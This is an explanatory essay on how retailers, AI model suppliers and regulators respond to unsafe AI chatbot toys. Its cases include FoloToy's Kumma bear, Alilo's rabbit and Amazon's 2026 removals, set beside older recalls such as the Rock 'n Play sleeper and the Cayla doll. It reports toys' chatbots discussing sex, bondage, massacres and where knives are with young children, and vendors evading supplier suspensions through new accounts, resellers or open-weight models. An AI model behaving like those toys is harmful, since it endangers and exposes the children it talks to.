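A vendor can reverse a server fix without anyone outside the company noticing. It might restore the old instructions because parents complain that the toy has become dull, or an engineer might overwrite the new ones by mistake. A fix can also weaken when a supplier retires the model, because instructions that kept the old model away from a subject may work less well on its replacement. Kumma's bad answers in 2025 came from two different companies' models, so a repair that PIRG had checked on one might not have worked on the other.

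If a vendor updates a toy every month and each update has an assumed 5% chance of bringing a fault back, the fault has a 46% chance of returning within a year (1 − 0.95^12). A toy could misbehave for weeks between two of PIRG's tests without affecting either result.

More frequent tests would help. A tester could ask the toy a few dozen questions each month and save the hour-long conversations for when the answers change. Vendors could make this easier by publishing a notice whenever they change the model or the safety instructions. A corrective action plan for a physical toy already has to explain the repair and how the company will prevent the fault from recurring, and a vendor could explain a software fix in the same way.

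### Moxie's shutdown

A product that receives fixes over the internet can also stop working when the company's servers shut down. Embodied's robot Moxie cost about $800 and needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. Nobody had found the robot dangerous, but it lost the ability to talk when Embodied ran out of money and went out of business in 2024. Parents had to explain this to children who had become attached to it.

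For a highly dangerous toy, a remote shutdown might be the best first step, because it would stop bad answers in every connected unit at once. But the family would be left with an expensive toy that no longer works, so without a refund they would be paying for the vendor's mistake. A vendor that is going bankrupt may have no money for refunds.

Before its servers closed, Embodied offered an update that let owners with some technical skill run its Moxie robot from their own computers. This kept some of the robots working, but no company could then send all of them a safety fix if someone later found a fault.

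## Retailers and model suppliers that cut products off

CloudPets were stuffed animals that let parents and children send each other voice messages over the internet. In February 2017 Troy Hunt, a security researcher, revealed that their maker, Spiral Toys, had left a customer database open to anyone who found it. The database held details of more than 800,000 accounts and the locations of about two million recordings. Shops kept selling the toys for more than a year. In 2018 the Mozilla Foundation commissioned a new security test, and the testers found that a stranger within Bluetooth range could still connect to a toy. Mozilla told the retailers, and by early June Walmart, Target and Amazon had stopped selling CloudPets.

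Publicity in 2017 hadn't persuaded Spiral Toys to fix the Bluetooth fault. The retailers had more to lose from the story and could respond more easily. Walmart wants the same parents to come back for groceries and school clothes, and the profit on one stuffed animal matters little to it. It can also act within hours, because it doesn't need an engineer to take down a web page.

A model supplier is in a similar position, since it can switch off a toy maker's account without physical access to the toys. Retailers and suppliers also deal with many vendors, so if a tester persuades Amazon to change its rules, the change affects toys the tester has never heard of.

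Large retailers don't always respond, though. My Friend Cayla was an internet-connected doll that Germany banned as a spying device. Target and Toys R Us stopped selling it after advocacy groups complained, according to Consumer Federation of America (2017). Walmart told the groups that it would stop too, but the doll was on its website in autumn 2017 until PIRG pointed it out in that year's toy report. Amazon took no action despite repeated requests. So a retailer's promise needs checking as much as a vendor's does, but it is easier to check because anyone can search a shop's website.

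### OpenAI's rules for toy makers

OpenAI forbids developers from using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". Harding reports that companies that aim products at children must also follow COPPA, the children's privacy law. OpenAI leaves toy makers to work out how to comply, but it can suspend the accounts of developers who break these rules.

Suspending a small toy maker costs OpenAI little. If a company had sold 10,000 bears and each used $2 worth of the model a month (both figures are invented), OpenAI would lose $240,000 a year in revenue. It would probably pay more than that to avoid being named in stories about a teddy bear that discusses sex.

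OpenAI would find it harder to cut off a bigger customer. It has an agreement with Mattel to bring "the magic of AI to Mattel's iconic brands". In a March 2026 letter to the FTC (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), two senators questioned why OpenAI would agree to this while advising that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would suspend Mattel as quickly as it suspended FoloToy.

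### How suppliers vet toy developers

PIRG tested what a toy maker has to do to get access to an AI model. Its researchers signed up for developer access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and published the results in March 2026 as *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*. The name they used, "PIRG AI Toy Inc." according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, would have suggested to a supplier that the applicant made AI toys.

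Four of the five model suppliers asked the researchers for only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Landymore reports that only Anthropic asked what they planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

A question on a form gives the supplier a list of customers who say they are making something for children. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that such a list was the least she would want. A vendor could still lie, but the supplier could then suspend it for the false answer without having to prove that its toy was unsafe.

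PIRG tested only the sign-up, and a supplier could still catch a bad toy later by monitoring what its model writes. OpenAI runs classifiers for this purpose, but it did not suspend FoloToy before PIRG's report, even though Kumma's worst conversations came from OpenAI's own GPT-4o. Either the classifiers missed those conversations or nobody acted on what they flagged.

Google's rule is stricter than OpenAI's, but Google doesn't seem to enforce it well. Google bars developers from using its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys advertised online as running on its Gemini models. Google Cloud has also published a customer story about Miko, whose robot is for children aged 5 to 10. Miko may have a separate agreement with Google on different terms. If so, parents can learn very little from the public rule about which toys Google has approved.

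### How vendors get round a suspension

FoloToy put Kumma back on sale about a week after OpenAI suspended the company. OpenAI told PIRG for the March 2026 report that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. PIRG noted that the advertisement could be false. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might instead have used a new account under a different name or one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

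If OpenAI's account is right, its suspension lasted for months but kept the Kumma bear off the market for only about a week. FoloToy repaired the bear anyway, perhaps because it expected PIRG to test it again. A vendor that cared less about its reputation could have switched to a different model supplier without changing anything else about the bear.

FoloToy's software makes it easy to switch model suppliers, since owners themselves could choose a different company's model on a web page. The new supplier may not know that another one has just suspended the vendor. Banks and insurers in many countries share fraud records for this reason, but there is no known equivalent for toy makers that lose access to a model.

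A vendor can also buy access through a reseller. Each request to OpenAI carries a secret key that identifies the account paying for it, so if a reseller serves 50 toy makers through one account, all their requests carry the reseller's key. Cutting off the reseller would also cut off the other 49 companies' toys, so OpenAI would first have to persuade the reseller to identify which customer makes the unsafe toy.

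This may be why OpenAI saw no traffic from the domain of Alilo, the maker of the rabbit that failed PIRG's tests in 2025 and 2026. The same explanation also has a legitimate version, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and a toy maker that bought them there would not need an OpenAI account. Checking the domain could not settle whether Alilo used OpenAI's models, because a developer can open an account with any email address.

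A supplier could also look for toys by using a program to search all its accounts for instructions to speak at a young child's level. The sample character in FoloToy's developer guide, for example, gives answers that a five-year-old can follow. The search would probably also flag many tutoring apps and children's authors, so someone would have to check the results by hand.

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot suspend a vendor that uses it. The vendor runs the model on its own computers or on computers rented from a hosting company. The developer may attach licence terms, but it has no account to close and never receives the child's words. OpenAI publishes some open-weight models, so a toy could run on OpenAI's technology without OpenAI being able to turn it off.

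Outsiders need to know who a toy's model supplier is before they can complain to it. In January 2026 more than 100 organisations and experts asked AI toy makers to publish their answers to a Senate inquiry and to be more open about their products, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026). If toy makers had to name their model supplier on the box, a tester who found a fault could write to that supplier right away.

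### The removals of November and December 2026

Retailers have an easier job in one respect, because they can stop selling a toy without knowing which model is inside it. In November 2026 NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys. The worst was the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that its maker advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. It described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. After NBC contacted the shops that sold it, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to take it off their websites. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, didn't reply and was still offering it on 17 November, Tangermann reported that day.

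PIRG published its 2026 toy report on the same Tuesday. It had bought six of the report's seven AI toys on Amazon. By Friday 20 November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys that PIRG flagged, including Alilo's rabbit and the GoLabs panda. Amazon also removed the Contixo cat.

The other two toys NBC tested had less alarming faults. Fitkol's B.B. Hue rabbit, sold as an educational toy, misspelled "apple" and "sunshine". The Smile Leizi AI Companion kept switching from English to Mandarin, and Smile voluntarily withdrew some of its toys, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). Contixo and Fitkol didn't answer repeated emails from NBC, and when a vendor doesn't respond, a retailer may be the only company that can stop its sales.

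Around the same time, a British group, Alliance 4 Children, tested a plush bunny, listed for ages three and up, that could connect to ChatGPT. (It seems to be a different toy from Alilo's rabbit, which is plastic.) The bunny suggested that a child could consent to being touched for pleasure. Amazon removed the listing, but 48 hours later the group found the toy there again under a different seller. Amazon then removed the second listing too, according to Bot Mutiny's *More Than 150 Child Safety Groups and Experts Urge Amazon and eBay* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

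Marketplaces have the same problem with ordinary toys. When the Australian consumer group CHOICE reported unsafe toys to several of them, Amazon and eBay removed the products. AliExpress replied that it couldn't find the baby rattle CHOICE had reported. CHOICE's *Toy safety failures from Temu, AliExpress, eBay and Amazon* says its researchers then found many similar rattles on the site. A marketplace that deletes one listing at a time can truthfully say it has removed every product reported to it, while shoppers keep buying the same product from other sellers.

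On Monday 23 November, Fairplay, Alliance 4 Children and the rest of a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay. They asked for action on the whole category, so that shops would no longer remove toys "one at a time after harm is found". Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, lists their demands:

- suspend all toys with built-in AI chatbots that sellers market to children under 16, or that those children are likely to use
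- keep the toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's privacy and psychological development
- stop listings that present chatbots to children as friends or trackers of "emotional growth", and correct contradictory age labels
- warn existing customers and offer them refunds

The coalition wanted answers by Christmas and said it would pass them on to Congress and the UK Parliament. This added a political threat to the commercial one, so it is harder to call the result purely private enforcement.

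Amazon promised little in its first reply. It said that third-party sellers had to comply with the law, that it was committed to children's safety, and that it had removed the products named in the complaints while it reviewed them. By the following week, its statement no longer mentioned the law. It told WSB-TV that brands would need its approval before selling AI toys and would have to meet extra safety and privacy rules. Fairplay announced on 2 December that Amazon was "far along" in removing most toys with AI chatbots.

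PIRG and NBC News had tested only ten toys between them that autumn, and Amazon had offered more than 50, so neither group had tested most of the toys that disappeared. Bad publicity for individual vendors would not have reached so many of them in two weeks.

eBay had not followed by 3 December. It told the Guardian that it continually evaluates its policies, engages with regulators and complies with the law, which left it free to change nothing. A vendor that loses its place on Amazon can still sell there. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. But Walmart had been selling both the Contixo cat and Alilo's rabbit, so either those controls failed or the toys met the requirements.

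FoloToy isn't on Fairplay's list of brands that Amazon removed. It also has its own website, where Amazon's rules don't apply. Retailers and model suppliers can do little to stop a vendor that sells this way and runs an open-weight model. The vendor would still need a way to take payments and find customers, and few parents will come across a toy that the big shops don't stock.

### What is known about Amazon's approval rule

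Amazon now requires advance approval for AI toys. Most products don't need it, but Amazon already required it for categories in which a fault could endanger someone, such as life jackets, car tyres and fire extinguishers. TechSpot reports that an approved toy must comply with privacy and design laws and have content filtering, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete their child's data.

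A toy can have all of these features and still fail PIRG's test. In November 2025, Kumma used an OpenAI model that came with safeguards, and the Miko 3 had parental time limits that didn't work. The useful questions are how well the filter has to work and who checks it. In its other restricted categories, Amazon may ask for extra liability insurance, tests by an outside laboratory or repeated tests over time. It isn't clear which of these it will ask of toy makers. Insurance alone would mainly show that a vendor could pay a claim.

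If Amazon does require tests, their length will matter, because the GoLabs panda and Alilo's rabbit became explicit only as conversations went on. Their timing will matter too, because a toy, unlike a tyre, can change after it passes if the vendor replaces its model. Amazon also refers to approving brands. Unless it reviews each product as well, a company could win approval with one toy and then sell a less safe one.

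Approval could at least change the incentives of the obscure sellers that testers almost never reach. The unbranded seller in the earlier example earned $50,000 a year from its toy and would not spend $10,000 on a fix because testers had only a 1% chance of finding the fault. If the seller makes its money on Amazon, and Amazon refuses to list the toy without the fix, spending the $10,000 protects the full $50,000 whether or not PIRG ever hears of the toy. This works only if Amazon can tell whether the toy has been fixed.

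WSB-TV's report that Amazon would pull "all" AI toys until they were proven safe overstates what had happened by 3 December. Fairplay's Rachel Franz told Giella that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks", and AI companions for adults stayed on sale. The exception for adults could become a large loophole. A seller who lists a plush rabbit with "for kids 3+" in the title and an age setting of 16 to 18 could delete those words, keep the setting and describe the rabbit as a companion for adults.

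Amazon also knows who bought each of the removed toys and could email every buyer in a day, but its public statements did not mention warnings or refunds.

### Whether liability explains the removals

A retailer may drop a dangerous product because it fears a lawsuit or a regulator's order more than bad publicity. For most of its history as a marketplace, Amazon argued that it only provided a place to sell and a delivery service. In July 2024, the CPSC rejected that argument in a case over hair dryers, carbon monoxide detectors and children's sleepwear.

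The case concerned "Fulfilled by Amazon", a service in which sellers keep ownership of their goods while Amazon stores and ships them and handles returns. US product safety law exempts companies that merely store or transport goods for others. The CPSC decided that Amazon did far more than that and was legally a distributor. Amazon had already stopped selling the products, contacted buyers and given them Amazon credit. Because it was a distributor, the CPSC could also order it to carry out a recall on the agency's terms, with clearer warnings and proper refunds.

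Courts have disagreed about whether customers can sue Amazon over other companies' products. A California appeals court allowed a claim in 2020 over a laptop battery that caught fire. The Texas Supreme Court ruled the other way in 2021 because Amazon had never owned the product, a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed.

So liability gives Amazon good reason to worry about a toy with a loose battery, but it explains the removal of AI toys much less well. A distributor's duties under the CPSC's rules mainly concern physical injury, and no US safety standard covers what a toy may talk about. The order also doesn't address toys that a seller ships from its own warehouse. Amazon also removed the Fitkol brand, whose toy rabbit was best known for a spelling fault: it couldn't spell "apple".

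The timing doesn't fit either. The CPSC had already decided that Amazon was a distributor when PIRG first criticised Alilo's rabbit in December 2025, yet Amazon was still selling the rabbit 11 months later. Amazon had also dropped CloudPets six years before that decision.

The state bans that begin in 2027 fit the timing better, since California's became law in September 2026. Amazon said it would not sell the toys in California once the state's ban takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Amazon would hardly need to promise this if it planned to keep all AI toys off its site for good, so it probably expects to approve some for sale in other states. The bans may have persuaded Amazon that this small and troublesome category was about to shrink.

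Consumer groups don't want toy safety to depend on such calculations. Which? (2025) argues that marketplaces "from Amazon Marketplace to AliExpress" have consistently failed to keep unsafe products off their sites, despite years of tests by Which?. Some toy makers agree. Their trade association, Toy Industries of Europe, complains in *TIE, NGOs and industry groups call on EU to close gaps* that EU law gives online platforms too few responsibilities. Its members compete with the cheap imports that a stricter law would keep out, but they may still be right about the gap.

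### Decisions without published standards

A vendor can fairly object that Amazon and OpenAI punish companies without disclosing their standards. Amazon removed Miko's robots along with the GoLabs panda, although PIRG had found no explicit conversations in its test of the Miko 3. Amazon gave no public reason for treating the products alike. OpenAI has never disclosed what FoloToy would have to do to get its access back. A vendor that doesn't know which fault got it cut off can't be sure what to fix.

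Amazon itself got far better treatment from the CPSC. The agency filed a complaint in 2021 that set out what Amazon was accused of, both sides argued their case, and the commissioners explained their decision in writing. Amazon could then go to court. But the process took years and left buyers waiting, so it is a poor model for dealing with a teddy bear that tells children where the knives are.

Fast decisions also leave little time to catch a bad test. Consumer Reports took two weeks to withdraw its mistaken car seat results, while in 2026 the shops took three days to remove the toys PIRG had tested. Half of yearly toy sales come in the last three months. If those sales were spread evenly over the 13 weeks, a vendor whose toys were wrongly removed for two weeks would lose about 8% of its yearly sales in that shop, and more in the busiest weeks of December.

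The objection is weaker for a brief removal than for a permanent one. Shops routinely choose what to sell and don't owe every toy maker a hearing. Money can also repair the damage from a mistaken removal, but it can't always repair the harm from leaving an unsafe product on sale. Amazon lets sellers appeal the removal of a listing, but it decides the appeals itself. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since it has sold its own talking devices for children, such as the Echo Dot Kids, for years. A small vendor might reasonably want to know whether those devices have to pass the same test.

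Amazon could address most of this by publishing the test, telling each vendor which part it failed, and letting an outside laboratory check the fix within a fixed time. Franz has also asked for a transparent process, although she would like Amazon to stop selling AI toys altogether. Toy makers need written criteria to know how to pass, and their critics need them to judge whether passing is meaningful.

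Some advocates would rather not leave the decision to retailers. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that some campaigners welcome state bans because they don't trust corporations to judge the safety of children's toys. Amazon wrote its approval rule in about a week and could drop it just as quickly, perhaps next spring, when fewer reporters are testing toys.

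## How fast tests and regulators lead to action

Amazon took three days to remove the toys in PIRG's November 2026 report, but the response was much slower if measured from PIRG's first criticism of one of them, Alilo's rabbit, eleven months before the report. Children had presumably been talking to the rabbit even before that.

A fault passes through four intervals before a family is safe from it:

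1. launch to first test, while nobody outside the company has looked for the fault
2. test to publication
3. publication to action, when a company or regulator first halts sales, cuts off the model or announces a recall
4. action to a remedy in the home, when the fault is gone from the units that families already own

The table applies these to five cases. A dash means that the dates are missing.

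| Case | Launch to first test | Test to publication | Publication to action | Action to remedy in the home | Longest known interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear, 2025 | – | – | 1 day | 10 days to FoloToy's fix, 27 to PIRG's published retest | action to remedy |
| Alilo rabbit, 2025–26 | – | – | about 11 months | no remedy known | publication to action |
| Rock 'n Play sleeper, 2009–19 | about 10 years | – | 4 days | still incomplete after 4 years | launch to first test |
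| My Friend Cayla doll, 2016–17 | – | 34 days | same day to more than a year | owners had to get rid of the doll | publication to action |
| Children's smartwatches, 2017–19 | – | – | about 15 months, for a different watch | – | publication to action |

The missing dates in the first column matter because the first interval may well be the longest for most AI toys. PIRG's researchers needed about ten minutes to get Kumma onto sexual topics and about twenty for Alilo's rabbit, according to Landymore in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, so nearly all of the interval is spent waiting for somebody to test the toy. If PIRG picked seven toys at random each year from a market of 50, a new toy would wait for about seven annual reports on average, and most toys would be off the market by then. In practice, the wait is probably longer for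 an obscure toy, since PIRG had already tested four of the 2026 report's seven toys in 2025.

Publishing annually can also lengthen the second interval. PIRG publishes its main report in November, when families are shopping for Christmas, so it may have to wait months to report a fault it finds in June. But it doesn't always wait for the next main report. It published its first results for Alilo's rabbit in December 2025, a month after that year's report.

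Kumma's fourth interval was short because FoloToy could make the repair on its own servers. On Monday 24 November 2025, FoloToy announced that its toys were back after "a full week of rigorous review" (Landymore, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). The company had told PIRG that it used its own moderation system rather than OpenAI's filters, so it could tighten the rules without waiting for OpenAI. Landymore suspects that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, which had just appeared among the models owners could choose. Switching models would have taken very little work, although OpenAI later said that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

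### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price, a Mattel brand, sold the Rock 'n Play, a small bed in which a baby slept at an angle, from 2009 to 2019. Babies died in it after rolling onto their side or stomach, and in other circumstances.

By 2017 the CPSC knew of at least 14 deaths, according to Consumer Reports (2023). In May 2018 the agency warned parents about "infant inclined sleep products". Kids In Danger's *KID’s Statement on the Fisher-Price Rock ‘n Play Sleeper Recall* (2019) points out that the warning named no brand. The agency told parents only to use the restraint, or to stop using the product once a baby could roll over. Many parents who owned a Rock 'n Play probably did not know that the warning applied to it.

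Consumer Reports had asked the CPSC for data, and the agency's staff mistakenly sent a version that identified the product. The magazine looked for further deaths and asked for comment before publishing. Several days later, on Friday 5 April 2019, the CPSC and Fisher-Price issued a joint warning that finally named the Rock 'n Play. CPSC (2019) reported ten deaths, counting only babies who had rolled over.

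The magazine's story, published on 8 April, linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. Consumer Reports' *Fisher-Price Must Recall the Rock ‘n Play Sleeper Immediately* called the official warning "long overdue". Fisher-Price blamed medical conditions and misuse for the additional deaths. On 12 April it recalled all 4.7 million sleepers and offered refunds (CPSC, *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock ‘n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths*, 2019).

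The product had been on sale for about ten years and came off the market four days after publication. The first official action came three days before publication, because the CPSC and Fisher-Price had learned from the request for comment that a story was coming.

No laboratory could have found this fault by watching babies sleep, because roughly 100 deaths among 4.7 million sleepers sold is only about one in 47,000. By the rule of three, testers would have needed to follow about 141,000 sleepers through normal use without a death to rule out a risk that small. An outside group could find the pattern only in records of deaths, and the CPSC had many of those. But a paediatrician could have criticised the design much earlier, because the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that babies sleep on a firm, flat surface.

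The recall did not end the fourth interval. CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023) repeated the recall almost four years later because at least eight babies had died in the sleepers since the first announcement. *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric* (2023) put total deaths at about 100.

Motherly's *Parents warned once again not to use Fisher Price Rock ‘n Play* quotes the CPSC as saying that about 70 more deaths had come to light since the recall, but most of those babies had died before it. If eight of roughly 100 deaths came after the recall, about 92 came before it, and the CPSC had announced only a little over 30 of those, about a third, by the day of the recall. Fisher-Price says that it couldn't confirm the circumstances in some of the reports, and the product may not have caused every death that happened in it.

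Second-hand sales kept the sleeper in use. *Chair Hoehn-Saric Letter to Mattel CEO Ynon Kreiz* says the CPSC sent 3,981 requests to take down listings for it over 13 months in 2022 and 2023, about ten a day, and asks Mattel to do more. Hoehn-Saric also counted 15 deaths in a similar sleeper that the company Kids2 had recalled, four of them after the recall. Consumer Reports had linked four deaths to that product in a story of 11 April 2019, before the recall, according to its article *New Recall of Dangerous Infant Sleepers is Important, But Process Flawed*.

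### Section 6(b)

The CPSC kept the Rock 'n Play's name out of its 2018 warning largely because of section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. Before the agency publishes information that would let people identify a manufacturer, it has to go through these steps:

1. It sends the company a summary, normally at least 15 days ahead.
2. The company can comment and object that the information is inaccurate or unfair.
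3. The CPSC considers the objections, and may change or withhold the information.
4. If it decides to publish anyway, it has to tell the company, which can ask a federal court to stop it.

Congress added the right to object and sue in 1981, according to *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. In 2008, Congress cut the notice period from 30 days to 15. The rules also cover information that journalists request under the Freedom of Information Act, so Consumer Reports would probably not have received the sleeper's name if the agency's staff had followed the rules. Gregg adds that the agency was still sending most of its notices by post.

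Other safety agencies have no such rule. The federal car safety agency, NHTSA, can name a car and publicly demand a recall without first asking the manufacturer to comment. Consumer Reports blames section 6(b) for similar delays over IKEA's Malm dresser and Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. The CPSC took about a month to warn the public about 39 reported incidents with the treadmill, including a death.

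Gregg calls this an effective veto for companies. The law firm Mintz (2020) disagrees, because the CPSC makes the final decision about what to release. The joint warning of April 2019 supports Mintz on this point, because the CPSC used it to tell parents to stop using the sleeper for babies of three months or older, and Fisher-Price didn't join that advice. But a company can cause a delay even without a veto, and a small agency that expects a long exchange of letters and possibly a lawsuit may well settle for a vague warning.

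Section 6(b) can't explain the whole delay over the Rock 'n Play either, and part of it was the CPSC's own choice. The agency named the product more than ten months after its first, unnamed warning, about 20 times the minimum notice period. The law lets the CPSC shorten that period if public health and safety require it. The agency also names products in its warnings about companies that won't cooperate, so it can name one when it is determined to.

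Some babies probably died because of the delay. If the 92 or so deaths before the recall were spread evenly over ten years, seven or eight happened in those ten months. A warning that named the product might have prevented some of them, though not all, since babies died even after the recall.

Mintz also defends the rule itself, arguing that many CPSC investigations find no hazard and that naming those products would damage companies needlessly and make them less willing to report problems. The concern about reporting doesn't apply to PIRG, which doesn't rely on companies to report their own faults, but it applies indirectly to Consumer Reports, whose story depended on records the CPSC had collected. If companies reported less to the agency, outside groups would also have less to find.

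In 2023 the CPSC proposed letting its staff repeat information already public without going through the notice procedure, as long as they added no description of their own. Consumer Reports supported the exemption but wanted the condition removed. Under such a rule, the CPSC could pass on a finding like PIRG's the day it came out.

### Cayla and the smartwatches

Europe is a good comparison, because authorities and shops in several countries received the same test results on the same day. The Norwegian Consumer Council hired Bouvet, a Scandinavian consultancy, to examine two internet-connected dolls, My Friend Cayla and Hello Barbie, and a toy robot called i-Que. Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) is dated 2 November, and the council published *#Toyfail* (2016) on 6 December. The council used at least some of the 34 days in between to recruit allies.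 Its *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016) announced that consumer groups in Europe and the US were filing complaints with their own authorities.

The main complaint about Cayla and i-Que was that strangers could secretly listen to a child through them. The companies behind the toys also reserved broad rights to use recordings of children's speech. Cayla's scripted lines about loving Disney films did not disclose the app provider's commercial relationship with Disney.

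Shops in Belgium and the Netherlands removed the Cayla doll the day the news came out, according to DataEthics.eu's *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016). A big Danish toy chain was still selling it three days later. In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, banned the doll as a hidden spying device and left parents to destroy the ones they owned. French authorities asked the companies for information. In the US, the groups complained to the FTC in December 2016 and were still demanding that it act a year later, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

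The third interval ranged from a few hours to more than a year. The evidence was the same everywhere, so the law probably explains much of the range. The shops needed no legal argument to act. Germany already banned microphones disguised as everyday objects, and a doll that strangers can listen through fits that description. The American groups had to argue that the companies had acted unfairly or deceptively, which takes longer to establish.

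In October 2017 the Norwegian Consumer Council published a test of children's smartwatches, which let parents phone and locate their child. It found that strangers could take over some of the watches and use them to track or contact the child. About 15 months later, on 1 February 2019, an EU alert announced the recall of a different watch with much the same fault, the Safe-KID-One from the German company Enox. Its data travelled unencrypted, and an attacker could make any of the watches call any number. According to Hunton's *EU Recalls Children’s Smartwatch Over Security Concerns*, an attacker could also locate the child by GPS.

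BBC's *Children's smartwatch recalled over data fears* describes the Enox recall as probably the first over a failure to protect user data, and reports that the European Commission ordered it. However, national authorities normally act on such products, and the test behind this alert came from Iceland. There is no direct link between the Norwegian test and the Enox recall, though other authorities may have learned from that test what to look for. If so, that took over a year, and any child with an Enox watch remained exposed in the meantime.

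### How long a toy recall usually takes

Under the CPSC's Fast Track procedure for quick recalls, the agency's staff make no preliminary finding that a product is defective if the company reports the hazard, stops selling the product and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days (about four weeks). By that standard, FoloToy stopped sales and repaired its product quickly, but Alilo's response fell far short.

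But the 20 days begin when the company reports, so a toy maker could sell a dangerous toy for five years before reporting it and still qualify for Fast Track.

*Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) measures a longer period for US toys, from a toy's first sale to the announcement of its recall, which combines the first three intervals. It links the delay to three factors: the company's recall strategy (whether it acts before or after incidents occur), the type of defect, and whether a toy company, a distributor or a retailer announces the recall. strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall* notes that each factor can delay or speed up the announcement.

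MacEwan University (2021) describes a later study by Muralidharan, Bapuji and Hora that looked more closely at defects. The study covered 833 toy recalls by 445 companies from 1988 to 2018, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*. The type of defect again affected how long the recall took. A button eye that comes off too easily is a design flaw, while lead paint is a manufacturing defect. Toy companies generally design their own products but almost always pay another company to make them, so they can blame a factory for lead paint but not for a badly designed eye.

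A chatbot's bad answer doesn't clearly belong to either category, because the vendor wrote the instructions and chose the model, but the supplier trained it. Each can blame the other, as FoloToy and OpenAI could have done over Kumma. That dispute would have taken longer than the repair did.

AI toys also differ in the evidence that starts a recall. A company that waits for incidents will hear about a choking child, but it may never hear about a toy that talks to a three-year-old about sex, because the conversation causes no physical injury and the child may not mention it. For this kind of fault, a test may be the only thing that ends the first interval.

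Lawmakers acted more slowly than shops. California's moratorium on AI toys begins more than 13 months after PIRG's first report on Kumma, and New York's begins on 22 February 2027, according to Giella. Both begin too late to cover the second Christmas after that report.

### Whether faster action brings more mistakes

A company or regulator that acts within days has less time to find out whether the test was right. Consumer Reports took two weeks to withdraw its mistaken car seat results in 2007. A shop that stopped selling the seats on the first day would have penalized several manufacturers because of wrong results.

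The Enox case is harder to judge. Enox said that Germany's Federal Network Agency, which had banned Cayla, passed its watch in December 2018, less than two months before the alert. According to Threatpost's *EU Recalls Children’s Smartwatch That Leaks Location Data*, Enox's chief executive said the Icelandic test was "excessive" or had perhaps been done on the wrong product. The company appealed. The two tests may have looked for different things and both been right, so the German result alone doesn't show that the recall was a mistake. But a parent could hardly have known which authority to believe.

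Whether to act before checking depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a wrongful halt in sales costs a vendor $2,000 a day, and that leaving a faulty toy on sale does harm worth $8,000 a day (both figures are invented). If q is the chance that the test is right, halting sales while somebody checks is the better choice when

q × 8,000 > (1 − q) × 2,000

which is true whenever q is above 20%. With the two costs reversed, the test would have to be at least 80% likely to be right. For a sleeper in which babies are dying, even a fairly small chance that the report is correct justifies an immediate halt. For a toy that misspells "apple", the shop can wait for the vendor's reply.

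A temporary halt also needs less evidence than an order to destroy the product, because the shop can reverse it.

For AI toys, speed is less likely to produce a false accusation than a poor repair. If PIRG has a recording of a toy bear explaining bondage, that is enough to show that the bear can do it. Finding out why it happened, and whether a new filter prevents it in an hour-long chat, takes much longer. However, a long review is not necessarily a good one. FoloToy gave itself about a week at the start of the Christmas season, and its bear still did well a year later. Alilo had eleven months, and its rabbit failed again.

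A vendor can respond both quickly and carefully. It can switch off a toy's open conversation feature on the day of the report, leave only the stories and songs that someone has checked, and take as long as it needs to repair that feature.

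## Which products and harms get tested

Fast action helps only with products that somebody has tested. PIRG bought four AI toys for its 2025 report and tested seven in 2026, so a family that owns a different AI toy can only guess whether it has similar faults. Testers also detect some harms much more easily than others. They can find out in an afternoon that a toy talks about sex, but they can't observe how growing up with the toy affects a child.

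### How much of the market the testers reach

Coverage is the number of products tested divided by the number on sale. For AI toys, estimates of the number on sale vary widely by source. The campaigners who wrote to Amazon and eBay found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Murray and colleagues reported more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China in 2025. Newsgd, a news site from China's Guangdong province, reports 2,450 registered companies for late 2025, but its count includes any business related to smart toys.

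| What counts as the market | Size | PIRG's seven toys as a share |
|---|---|---|
| AI toys on Amazon's US site, 2026 | more than 50 | less than 14% |
| AI toy companies in China, 2025 | more than 1,500 | less than 0.5%, if each sells one toy |
| Smart-toy companies in China, late 2025 | 2,450 | about 0.3%, if each sells one toy |

The Chinese counts probably make coverage look worse than it is for an American family. Some of those companies may sell only in China, make parts for other companies' toys, or have registered without ever selling anything. The Amazon count makes coverage look better than it is, because it leaves out toys that vendors sell through their own websites.

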